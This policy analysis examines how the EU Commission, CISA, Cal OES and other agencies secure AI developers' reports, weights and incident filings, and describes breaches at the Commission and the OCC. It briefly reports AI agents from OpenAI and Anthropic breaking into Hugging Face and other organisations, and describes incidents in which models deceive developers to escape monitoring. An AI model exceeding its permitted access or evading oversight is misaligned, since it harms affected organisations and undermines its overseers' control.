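### What the Commission may demand from a developer

Under the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and which took effect on 10 August, access through "appropriate technical means" may include the source code, the model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This did not surprise the industry, since MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* had reported that the draft covered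 code, weights and hosting.

"Access to model weights" could mean that a tester works with the weights on the developer's computers, or that the Commission receives a copy. The regulation leaves this choice to the Commission's decision in each case, which must specify the technical means and conditions of access. This is probably the most important choice in the procedure for security, and the regulation states no preference for keeping the weights on the developer's computers.

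Two other provisions could weaken a developer's defences. Developers must make sure that no technical constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. Yet some of the best protections against theft are constraints, such as an interface that resists copying or a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. A developer that keeps these protections in place during an evaluation risks the Commission treating them as obstruction.

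The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is reasonable, because a developer that could read the testers' questions could train its model to answer them well, which would invalidate the test. But developers also use logs to detect theft. If someone stole a Commission tester's key while logging was off, the developer might not notice, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log instead. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise, such as letting the developer record when a key is in use and how much data leaves, but not the questions.

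Outside experts may carry out the tests, and the Commission may well need them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 AI Office staff work on AI safety. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or can use, information security protocols. The expert must maintain those protocols throughout the appointment and follow the same rules on necessity, cybersecurity and deletion as the authorities. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to do so. It also reviews the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, which reduces the chance that a rival's consultant will examine a model.

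A developer can comment on the choice of expert, but only on the Act's selection criteria, which concern expertise, independence and diligence. These criteria do not clearly cover security at the expert's office, so the developer may have no formal way to object if that security is weak, even though it affects the risk of theft more than anything else about the expert.

### How documents reach the Commission, and who else reads them

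Companies must send documents to the Commission digitally, though in exceptional cases they can use registered mail or deliver them by hand. Each document needs a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not encrypt the contents, and the regulation does not mention encryption. The Commission may, but does not have to, issue technical specifications for the channel. If a file contains malware, the Commission treats it as never received, which helps protect the Commission's network but does not keep the sender's information confidential.

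Once the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the rules, the developer has a right to see the evidence. The Commission opens its unredacted file to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has hired. These advisers cannot be the developer's employees. If the file includes a competitor's documents, they can read the competitor's secrets but may not pass them on to their client. An adviser who takes a job with the client or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and confirm that he or she no longer has the documents.

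The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and it can make advisers read some documents at its premises instead of sending them copies. Doing this for the most sensitive documents would keep them off the networks of several law firms, but the regulation does not require the Commission to do it for any kind of document.

Developers also have to meet deadlines to protect their secrets. The Commission can ask a company to mark the confidential parts of each document, give reasons and supply a redacted version. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim of confidentiality, the company has one week to object before disclosure. Companies that supplied documents voluntarily are treated as having agreed to let the accused party's side see them, which a developer might easily overlook when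 answering a friendly enquiry.

The industry was complaining about trade secrets before these procedures existed. When Google agreed to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could hold back AI development in Europe. The European Commission's answer, in the opening recitals of the implementing regulation, is largely procedural. The Commission must specify the access it wants, so that developers have legal certainty and the demand stays proportionate, and it must weigh the need to disclose each document against the harm to whoever supplied it. This is a reasonable answer to a company worried that its competitors' lawyers will see its documents, but it does not address hacking.

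### The cybersecurity regulation for EU institutions

Protection against hackers depends mostly on a separate law, Regulation 2023/2841, which took effect in January 2024 and covers the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. Each had to set up a framework for managing cybersecurity risks by April 2025, put protective measures in place by September 2025, and adopt a cybersecurity plan by January 2026. They must also assess how mature their defences are at least every two years. When a significant incident occurs, they have 24 hours to send an early warning to CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification.

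The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board checks compliance. It can send an institution a reasoned opinion or a warning, recommend an audit, and in serious cases advise member states and other EU bodies to suspend data flows to the institution. It cannot impose fines. Its members come from the institutions it supervises, including the Commission. This is still more oversight than the published accounts of the American framework describe, where the receiving agency may be approving its own systems. But incident reports go to CERT-EU, not to the companies whose documents were on the affected system. The regulation also sets no special standard for AI material, so a developer's security plan could lawfully be stored with the same protection as a travel claim unless the Commission's own risk assessment singles it out.

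### The first requests under the Act

The Commission's powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported for Reuters that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. The Commission then sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

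WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, warns that an inaccurate reply to such a request, or a refusal of access, can itself lead to enforcement. It advises companies to decide in advance who will answer, who will review the answer and how to check it. Companies have less influence over what happens to the information after they send it than over its accuracy.

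In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the letters. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' finding that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Full answers would explain how each company contains a dangerous model and where the containment failed, which would be especially useful to somebody who wanted to get a model out.

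*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One exemption, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which hardly describes a commercial model. Another excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

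If the companies win that argument, the Commission may lose its power to demand more about the incidents, but it will already have their replies. Article 78 should still protect those replies, because it covers anything authorities obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", whatever the outcome of a case. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing the replies and might open formal proceedings that month or in January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. These were requests for information, and the Commission has not announced any use of its power to demand a model's code or weights.

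### Break-ins at the Commission

On 22 October 2026, while the Commission was collecting this material, its staff detected the first signs of a cyberattack on its own systems. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) linked the intrusion to ARTEX, a publicly available AI hacking platform. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, partly because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reported that the Commission's highest crisis-management body met urgently in early November.

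The Commission confirmed the attack only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. It then knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly. Four days later it announced that intruders had taken personal data from EU Academy, a public training website. According to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026), the data included names and email addresses, and a spokesperson would not say how many people were affected or whether the attack was under control. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported the same day that the attack was still going on and that the Commission suspected a group backed by China. The Commission officially declined to name anyone before the investigation ended.

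The Commission had already found traces of another attack that January, on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The attack may have exposed some employees' names and phone numbers. In March, intruders got into cloud accounts behind its public Europa websites and took data.

None of the public accounts of these attacks mentions AI Act material, as stolen or safe. The intruders are known to have taken only fairly minor material, and a training website is far removed from the AI Office's case files, so it would be wrong to conclude that Article 78 has failed. The timing is still uncomfortable, because the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models in the same month that the Commission discovered the intrusion, and it had their replies by early December. A state-backed group inside the Commission's network during those weeks would have had good reason to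 look for those replies.

The Commission's handling of the EU Academy leak gives some idea of what a developer could expect. EU data-protection law required it to inform the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for personal data held by EU institutions, and it did. It told users through a notice on the website rather than by writing to each of them, according to *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν* (Παναγιωτοπούλου, 2026), published on the Greek news site iefimerida. The Commission also defended its general silence about the attack by saying that describing its countermeasures could help the attackers. The notification duties apply because names and email addresses are personal data. A description of how a company contains its models usually is not, so if intruders had taken one, the same law would not have required the Commission to tell anybody.

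## Reporting laws and the security of the reports they collect

Article 78 of the EU AI Act leaves the authorities to decide how much cybersecurity is adequate. An older American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), sets a specific minimum level of security for CISA, the agency that receives reports. The law will make companies in sectors such as energy and health care tell CISA when they suffer a serious hack. Congress did not write it for AI, but it could cover a large AI developer as part of the information technology sector. Each report must describe, where applicable, the flaws the attackers exploited and the defences they got past, and another attacker could learn a lot from that.

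### CIRCIA's minimum standard

The protections are in section 681e of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. Most of the section sets legal limits on how reports can be disclosed and used. Reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents. Filing one does not waive trade-secret protection, and nobody can use the report itself as evidence in court. Federal officials may use the contents only for listed purposes, such as finding a software flaw or prosecuting the hackers. CISA must remove the victim's identity before it shares information from a report with other companies or the public.

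The only sentence on technical protection, headed "Digital security", requires CISA to collect, store and protect the reports at least to the standard for "moderate impact" federal systems under FIPS 199 or its successor.

Under CIRCIA, an agency cannot give the system that holds its incident reports a low rating for the harm a breach would do. Normally each agency makes that judgment itself, so one that thought the reports fairly harmless could choose a low rating.

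CISA can still choose the high level, and there is a good case for doing so. Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity* gives the agency's estimate that the rules could cover 316,244 organisations, which would submit a total of 210,525 reports over an analysis period ending in 2033. Although the theft of one report might do serious harm to one company, which fits the definition of moderate, a hostile state that stole the whole collection would learn which weaknesses recur across American infrastructure.

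### What "moderate" obliges an agency to do

A rating takes effect through three other NIST documents. *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*, also called FIPS 200, lists 17 areas, such as access control and staff training, in which every agency must meet minimum requirements. Agencies meet them by choosing measures from a catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. A companion volume sets three baselines of measures from that catalogue, one for each impact level. The moderate baseline has 287 measures, compared with 149 for low and 370 for high.

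myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists some of the differences between the moderate and high levels. At the moderate level, an agency must promptly disable accounts that should no longer be in use and those of people it considers high-risk. It must also control where information can flow within and between its systems. Only the high level requires it to monitor accounts for unusual use and to stop people from evading the flow controls by encrypting what they send.

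Suppose an intruder steals a CISA analyst's password and downloads 2,000 reports at three in the morning through an encrypted connection. Both high-level measures target roughly this kind of theft. A moderate system must still have general monitoring, which might catch the intruder, but CIRCIA does not guarantee the two more specific measures.

Agencies can also tailor a baseline by adding, adjusting or dropping measures to suit the system, so two systems with the same rating may differ quite a lot. The moderate level is still a much better standard than a word like "appropriate", because an auditor can check that each measure on the list works and record which ones are missing.

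### Copies that leave CISA

CIRCIA's minimum security requirements apply to CISA, but another section of the U.S. Code requires CISA to share each report within 24 hours with the federal agency responsible for the industry concerned and any other appropriate agency. This sharing is useful because an attack on one power company may soon hit another, though it also means that a report can be in several agencies' systems a day after it arrives.

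The digital-security sentence does not bind the other agencies that receive copies of reports from CISA. They must follow the general federal rules, under which each agency rates its own systems, so one could lawfully put a copy on a system that it rates low. Company reports that other agencies pass to CISA are better protected, because CISA must honour any stricter security or confidentiality duties that the sending agency had. Congress could have applied the same principle to the copies that CISA sends out.

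CIRCIA also sets no date for deleting a report, and does not require CISA to tell a company that someone has stolen its report. The law's rules on removing information cover only personal data unrelated to the threat. In its proposed rule, CISA (2024) planned to scan incoming reports for such data, limit access to trained staff who need to know, and add instructions to the web form about what to leave out. It decided not to forbid companies from including unnecessary personal data, because it would then have had to reject some reports, and companies might have missed their deadlines while fixing them. That trade-off is sensible for a form that victims fill in during an emergency, but the procedures focus more on personal data, such as a home address, than on a diagram of the company's network.

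### A final rule still under review

Companies will not have to send these reports until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to issue the rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the review was still pending. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft's text was not public and that the White House had often cleared final rules within a few weeks.

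When the reporting requirements of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act take effect, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA, while companies may do so voluntarily. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form, which asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception or an insider. The answers should help CISA connect attacks that look unrelated, and would help anyone who stole them do much the same.

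CIRCIA's minimum security requirements are therefore largely untested on the high volume of reports they were meant to protect. CISA's record gives some reason for concern, because hackers broke into the agency in January 2024 while it held companies' security information.

### California's reports to an emergency agency

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Reports under the law go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says this suddenly makes the office an important governing body for frontier AI.

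Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They also include thefts of model weights, but only if somebody is hurt or killed as a result. The deadline is 15 days after discovery (Mayer Brown, 2025). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

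Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are probably the more sensitive documents, because they can concern models the public does not know about, and a few years of them would show how a company's worries have changed as its models improved.

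Both go through a web portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents. Because it therefore has to be reachable from the internet, a careful agency would promptly move each submission to a separate system that the portal cannot read, but SB 53 does not require this.

The California Legislature's *Bill Text* exempts incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public-records law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), Cal OES or the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The disclosure law does not require the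 recipient to protect its copy in any particular way.

Cal OES also has a security duty, but only for the reports on internal use. It must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and protect them from unauthorised access. This wording is stronger than "appropriate", and the need-to-know rule limits the number of insiders. But nobody outside Cal OES has to check which precautions it considers necessary. Incident reports do not get the same protection, even though an account of how a model got around its developer's monitoring could be just as useful to a thief.

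Two other features of SB 53 reduce what an attacker could steal. An incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The state does not ask for log files or architecture diagrams. Cal OES can also accept a federal reporting system as a substitute, even if that system does not send reports to California. If the federal government sets one up, a developer could file only once, leaving one fewer copy to steal.

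### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows, to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

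The shorter deadline makes a report more likely to describe a weakness that is still open, because three days after an incident a company may still be working out how its controls failed. New York limits the risk by asking, as California does, for only a short and plain statement. Its law also lets developers black out trade secrets and sensitive security details in the safety documents they publish. These redactions keep the details from the public but do not secure the copies the state holds.

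The RAISE Act specifies no technical standard for the department. This is slightly odd, because the department wrote one of the country's stricter cybersecurity regulations, which requires banks and insurers to encrypt sensitive data, test their defences every year, and report breaches within 72 hours. That regulation doesn't bind the department itself, but the department presumably knows how to meet such rules, and legislators could have required it to follow them for AI reports.

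### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A federal reporting system is so far only a proposal. In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give developers of designated models seven days to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce.

The list of events is much broader than California's. It covers a model trying to evade human oversight, a credible attempt to steal weights, and signs that a model can greatly speed up AI research or help build weapons. It also covers near misses, where only luck prevented such an event. Each report must identify the attacker, the method of attack, the system's vulnerability and the safeguard that failed, as far as the developer knows them. Together, these reports from every leading developer would show which attacks on AI companies have worked.

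The bill mentions the security of this material twice. When the Secretary writes the reporting rules, they must, to the maximum extent practicable, set up "clear, secure, and straightforward mechanisms" for submitting reports. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary must also establish procedures to "appropriately protect" sensitive information from unauthorised disclosure. NIST's definitions treat theft by a hacker as a form of unauthorised disclosure, so the second duty should cover hacking as well as leaks by officials. The bill sets no impact level, encryption requirement, or other test of whether the Secretary has done enough to meet either duty. Commerce would have to rate the system under FIPS 199, like any other federal system, but it would choose the rating itself.

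The AI Incident Reporting Act handles onward sharing better than CIRCIA. The Secretary may pass reports to other agencies, including intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and the same protections and limits on use then bind the recipient. Any procedures Commerce adopted, strict or weak, would arguably apply to recipients too.

The bill's protections for shared information do not cover Congress. They apply to any "agency", a term the bill takes from a federal statute whose definition excludes Congress. Yet the Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the reports, within 48 hours if there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The bill does not specify how much the leaders must be told, so the Secretary could brief them in person and leave no documents behind or, less securely, email each office a copy of the report.

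The AI Incident Reporting Act would let Commerce inspect a developer's records and fine it up to $2 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. It gives no one a comparable power to inspect how Commerce handles the reports. It also sets no deadline for deleting them and doesn't require anyone to warn a developer whose report has been stolen.

### Other bills before Congress

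Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a few weeks earlier. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, CAISI would receive incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent risks. Licensed private firms would also audit each large developer every six months, and CAISI would receive the results. The audits would examine how developers secure their weights, so CAISI would hold regular expert reviews of the defences at every leading company. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the auditing and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk.

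State attorneys general could also choose to receive the safety reports. If 20 of them did, and each of the 21 offices, including CAISI, had a hypothetical 2% chance a year of losing its copy, the yearly chance of at least one loss would be about 35% (1 − 0.98^21), compared with 2% if only CAISI had a copy. Letting state officials read the reports on a federal system would give them the same information without creating 20 more copies. The draft would also end CAISI's authority after three years, so it is important to decide in advance who would then keep or destroy the files.

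Some bills would give the government access to the models themselves, as well as reports about them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over any materials the programme needed on request, such as source code, training data and model weights. The bill does not specify how the department must secure them. The department has decades of experience in guarding nuclear weapons secrets, and the bill provides for classified testing, to which the rules for classified information would apply. However, those rules would protect only what the department chose to classify, and a developer's weights are not classified just because they are valuable.

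U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require that the National Security Agency get access to models at least 21 days before release, including the weights and the software needed to run them. The agency would also run a test-bed where infrastructure companies, researchers and other federal agencies could try unreleased models. The bill calls the test-bed "secure" several times but doesn't define the word. The NSA is probably one of the better places to keep a set of weights, but opening the test-bed to outsiders would give attackers many more accounts to steal. Incident reports would be voluntary and go to NIST, and the bill would keep them confidential and exempt them from records requests.

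The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues, came closest to setting a proper standard, but the standard was for developers. The bill, which expired when that Congress ended, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. It would have required CISA to develop or identify cybersecurity standards for protecting "model weights and other sensitive information", and developers to meet them. The office would only have had to establish procedures for protecting what companies sent it. A document could therefore have been subject to CISA's standards at the company but only to the office's own procedures after it was submitted. At least one employee from each of several other agencies would also have worked at the office for a year or more, which would have brought in both expertise and a changing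 group of insiders.

Another proposal, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains no security duty. It would authorize CAISI's work in statute for five years, under a slightly different name. Material from companies would be exempt from records requests, and the centre could not let regulators use it against the company or publish it without consent. But the centre could share information with similar institutes in friendly countries. Sending a test report to a foreign institute does not make it public, so the consent rule would not clearly apply. The foreign institute would also not have to promise any particular level of security.

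The drafters of these bills seem to have worried most that companies would refuse to cooperate for fear of lawsuits, regulators and competitors. Legal secrecy addresses those fears and is easy to write into a statute, whereas a security standard costs money and can go out of date. CIRCIA has a fairly simple way to keep its standard from going out of date, which is to cite one that NIST can update and add the words "or any successor document".

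### The EU's platform for exploited software flaws

Reports about unfixed flaws may be the most dangerous to collect. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The law covers ordinary products, which could include an AI company's downloadable apps.

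Makers submit their reports through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to the cybersecurity response team of one member state, normally the country where the maker has its main base. That team then passes it to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is sold, which for popular software means most of the EU.

In October 2023, while legislators were negotiating the law, more than 50 cybersecurity experts objected in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government bodies would have access to a real-time database of unpatched flaws, which would be a tempting target for hackers. They also feared that governments would use the flaws for spying and that researchers would become reluctant to report problems. The experts asked legislators to drop the requirement, or at least to delay each report until 72 hours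 after a fix or workaround was available.

Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but changed how the reports are shared. Reports now go to a national team as well as to ENISA, and the national team can delay passing one on for justified cybersecurity reasons. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only notice that a report exists and general information about the product and the exploit. The early reports are also fairly general. A maker must describe the nature of the flaw but does not have to supply a working attack, and it can indicate how sensitive it considers the information.

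These changes answer part of the objection, because a thief who broke into the platform would find fewer complete instructions for exploiting flaws than the experts feared. But a general description is more useful to a thief now than it was in 2023, because an AI model that is good at finding flaws can search the part of the product it points to. Sharing is also the default, and an official often has only hours to decide whether to delay it.

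The law gives ENISA more specific security duties than most of the American texts give their agencies. ENISA must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the platform and work with the national teams to write specifications for running it securely. The specifications must include strict protocols and need-to-know sharing for flaws that have no fix. If the platform suffers a security incident, ENISA must promptly notify the national teams and the European Commission. It does not have to notify the makers of the products whose flaws were exposed, although they could speed up a fix.

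### The laws compared

The table covers only duties that each text itself places on the receiving agency. It omits the Great American AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, and the AI Security and Innovation Act, which has no such duties. General rules fill some of the gaps. For example, inspectors general review the information security of federal agencies every year, but they examine a sample of systems and may never examine the one that holds AI reports.

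| Law or bill | Named security standard | Minimisation | Deletion | Notice of a breach at the agency | Audit of the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, 2022) | FIPS 199 moderate or higher | For personal data | Only for irrelevant personal data | None | None |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | None | Short statements and summaries | None | None | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | None | Short statements | None | None | None |
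| AI Incident Reporting Act (US bill, 2026) | None | Rules should avoid duplication and undue burden | None | None | None |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US bill, 2025) | None | Materials the programme needs | None | None | None |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (US bill, 2026) | None | None | None | None | None |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (US bill, 2024, expired) | None for the office | Extra materials only if the office thinks them necessary | None | None | None |
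| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, 2024) | None, but ENISA must write specifications | General descriptions at first | None | To national teams and the Commission, not to the maker | None |

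## Two US agencies that were hacked while holding companies' secrets

Most AI reporting laws let the receiving agency decide how well to protect what it collects. American agencies have long made that decision for other industries' secrets, and some of them have been hacked. An intruder had access to email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, for well over a year. At CISA, which sets cybersecurity rules for other civilian agencies, an intruder had access for a few days to a device that protected chemical companies' security plans.

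### The break-in to the OCC's email

The OCC's examiners collect some of banks' most sensitive information. Besides financial data, banks regularly send them reports on their cyber defences and assessments of their weaknesses, as Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (2025). Banks also pass on the contents of National Security Letters, demands from federal investigators that can name the secret targets of terrorism and espionage cases.

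The hacker got in through a service account, which is used by a program rather than a person. It had administrator privileges in the OCC's Microsoft cloud, so it could open other people's mailboxes. According to Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the account did not have multifactor login. Service accounts often lack it because no person is there to approve each login. An agency can compensate by accepting logins only from known locations and limiting which mailboxes the account can open. The OCC traced the hacker's logins to a commercial VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from, so a location rule might well have stopped them.

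The hacker had access to the mailboxes of about 103 OCC employees, including senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) dates the start of the access to May 2023, citing a draft letter to Congress from the OCC's chief information officer. An earlier version of this Bloomberg story, carried by Claims Journal (2025), gave June 2023, but the letter is better evidence because the OCC had the logs. The hacker had access to roughly 150,000 emails over at least 20 months, until February 2025.

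On 11 February 2025, a Microsoft security team alerted the OCC to unusual activity between the service account and staff mailboxes. The OCC confirmed the next day that nobody had authorised the activity, then reviewed all its email logs since 2022. The logs had apparently contained evidence of the intrusion for months, but nobody had recognised it.

The OCC also runs dedicated systems for receiving banks' files, including a portal called BankNet and a Large File Transfer service. The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike found no sign that the hacker had moved from the email system into any other, but the stolen emails and attachments still contained supervisory information from banks. A secure portal protects a document only while it stays there. If an examiner downloads a file and emails it to a colleague, the emailed copy is much less protected, and the bank that uploaded the file would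 not know.

### How the banks found out

The OCC reported the incident to CISA and first told the public on 26 February, when it said it had found "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no indication of any impact on the financial sector (OCC, 2025). On 7 April it classified the breach as a "major incident", which legally requires an agency to notify Congress, and it did so the next day. It wrote to the banks' chief executives on 14 April, 62 days after Microsoft's warning. Some banks had learned from Bloomberg's reporting how serious the breach was.

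The OCC (2025) said in its letter that it knew which messages and attachments the hacker had opened but was still working out what they contained. It promised to tell each bank if the hacker had seen information specific to that bank. Meanwhile, it would give every bank a list of the email domains that appeared in the stolen messages, so they could search their own sent mail.

Most of the delay therefore came after the OCC had shut the hacker out, while its staff and a contractor read through the emails. An agency that kept a simple register of what it had received, from whom, and where each copy was stored could have warned most of the senders within days. A mailbox makes a poor register because it mixes a bank's security assessment with routine emails.

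Banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. SIFMA (2025), a securities-industry group, and three other trade associations complained to the Treasury Secretary that the OCC had far exceeded the limit it imposes on banks. The comparison is slightly unfair because the banks' 36 hours begin only once they have judged the incident serious, but the OCC still took a week to write to the banks after determining that it had suffered a "major incident".

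CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident* reported that the acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, promised to fix "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". He also referred to missed internal findings, which suggests that someone at the agency had already identified at least part of the problem. The OCC said it had tightened its oversight of the contractor managing its email. It also began applying to its Microsoft systems the security settings that CISA had ordered federal agencies to adopt.

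### What the banks stopped sending

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Bank of America also reportedly paused some electronic sharing, according to Sagalow (2025) in S&P Global. The move was unusual because banks can't normally refuse an examiner. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that it signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC".

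Supervision continued, however, and the OCC's examiners who work inside the banks kept their access to bank information. The pause mainly reduced the number of copies the OCC received, and it could still read what it needed. This is evidence that a regulator can inspect an AI developer without keeping its own copy of the developer's security plan, at least for a while and where its inspectors already work at the company.

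Citigroup, which was under closer supervision than its rivals because of an OCC consent order (a binding agreement to correct problems), did not limit its sharing. Companies seem less free to withhold information the more they have to fear from their regulator, and some AI developers now have the same worry about the US government's "voluntary" model review.

According to the trade associations' letter, some local OCC examiners still expected banks to send sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was investigating, even after many banks had disconnected. The associations wanted agencies to suspend requests for information during a breach, which seems sensible unless a bank is close to failing.

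In June 2025, four months after the discovery, banks were still working on reconnecting to the OCC. The OCC had supplied independent assurances about some of its systems, but the associations warned that forcing banks to reconnect early could make them break their own rules on risky suppliers. By July 2026 the industry described uploads to regulators' portals as frequent, so electronic sharing had largely resumed, but it is unclear whether each of the three banks resumed sending everything it had sent before.

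Late on 25 February 2026, a security researcher reported a flaw in the OCC's BankNet and related systems, under a policy that invites outsiders to look for flaws. The OCC fixed it the next day and suspended access to nine systems, including Large File Transfer (OCC, 2026). Staff from the OCC and the Treasury spent the weekend reviewing months of activity logs. In a follow-up notice, the OCC said that nobody except the researcher had gained access during the period it examined, and that no data had left the systems (OCC, 2026).

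The OCC handled this incident much better than the email breach, because it told the public quickly and checked the logs before reopening. But in April 2025 it had asked Mandiant and CrowdStrike to review these two file-sharing systems. Either the reviews missed the flaw or the flaw appeared afterwards. Either way, a bank that relied on the 2025 reviews would have been too confident ten months later.

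### The regulators' promise of July 2026

In July 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agreed on a common approach to banks' most sensitive files. Under their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank tells examiners which of the requested documents it considers highly sensitive. Likely examples are network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (staged break-ins to find weaknesses), and technical details of specific flaws. If the examiners agree, they will consider reading the documents at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accepting a redacted or summarised version. They can still take a copy afterwards if they need it for their records and their superiors approve.

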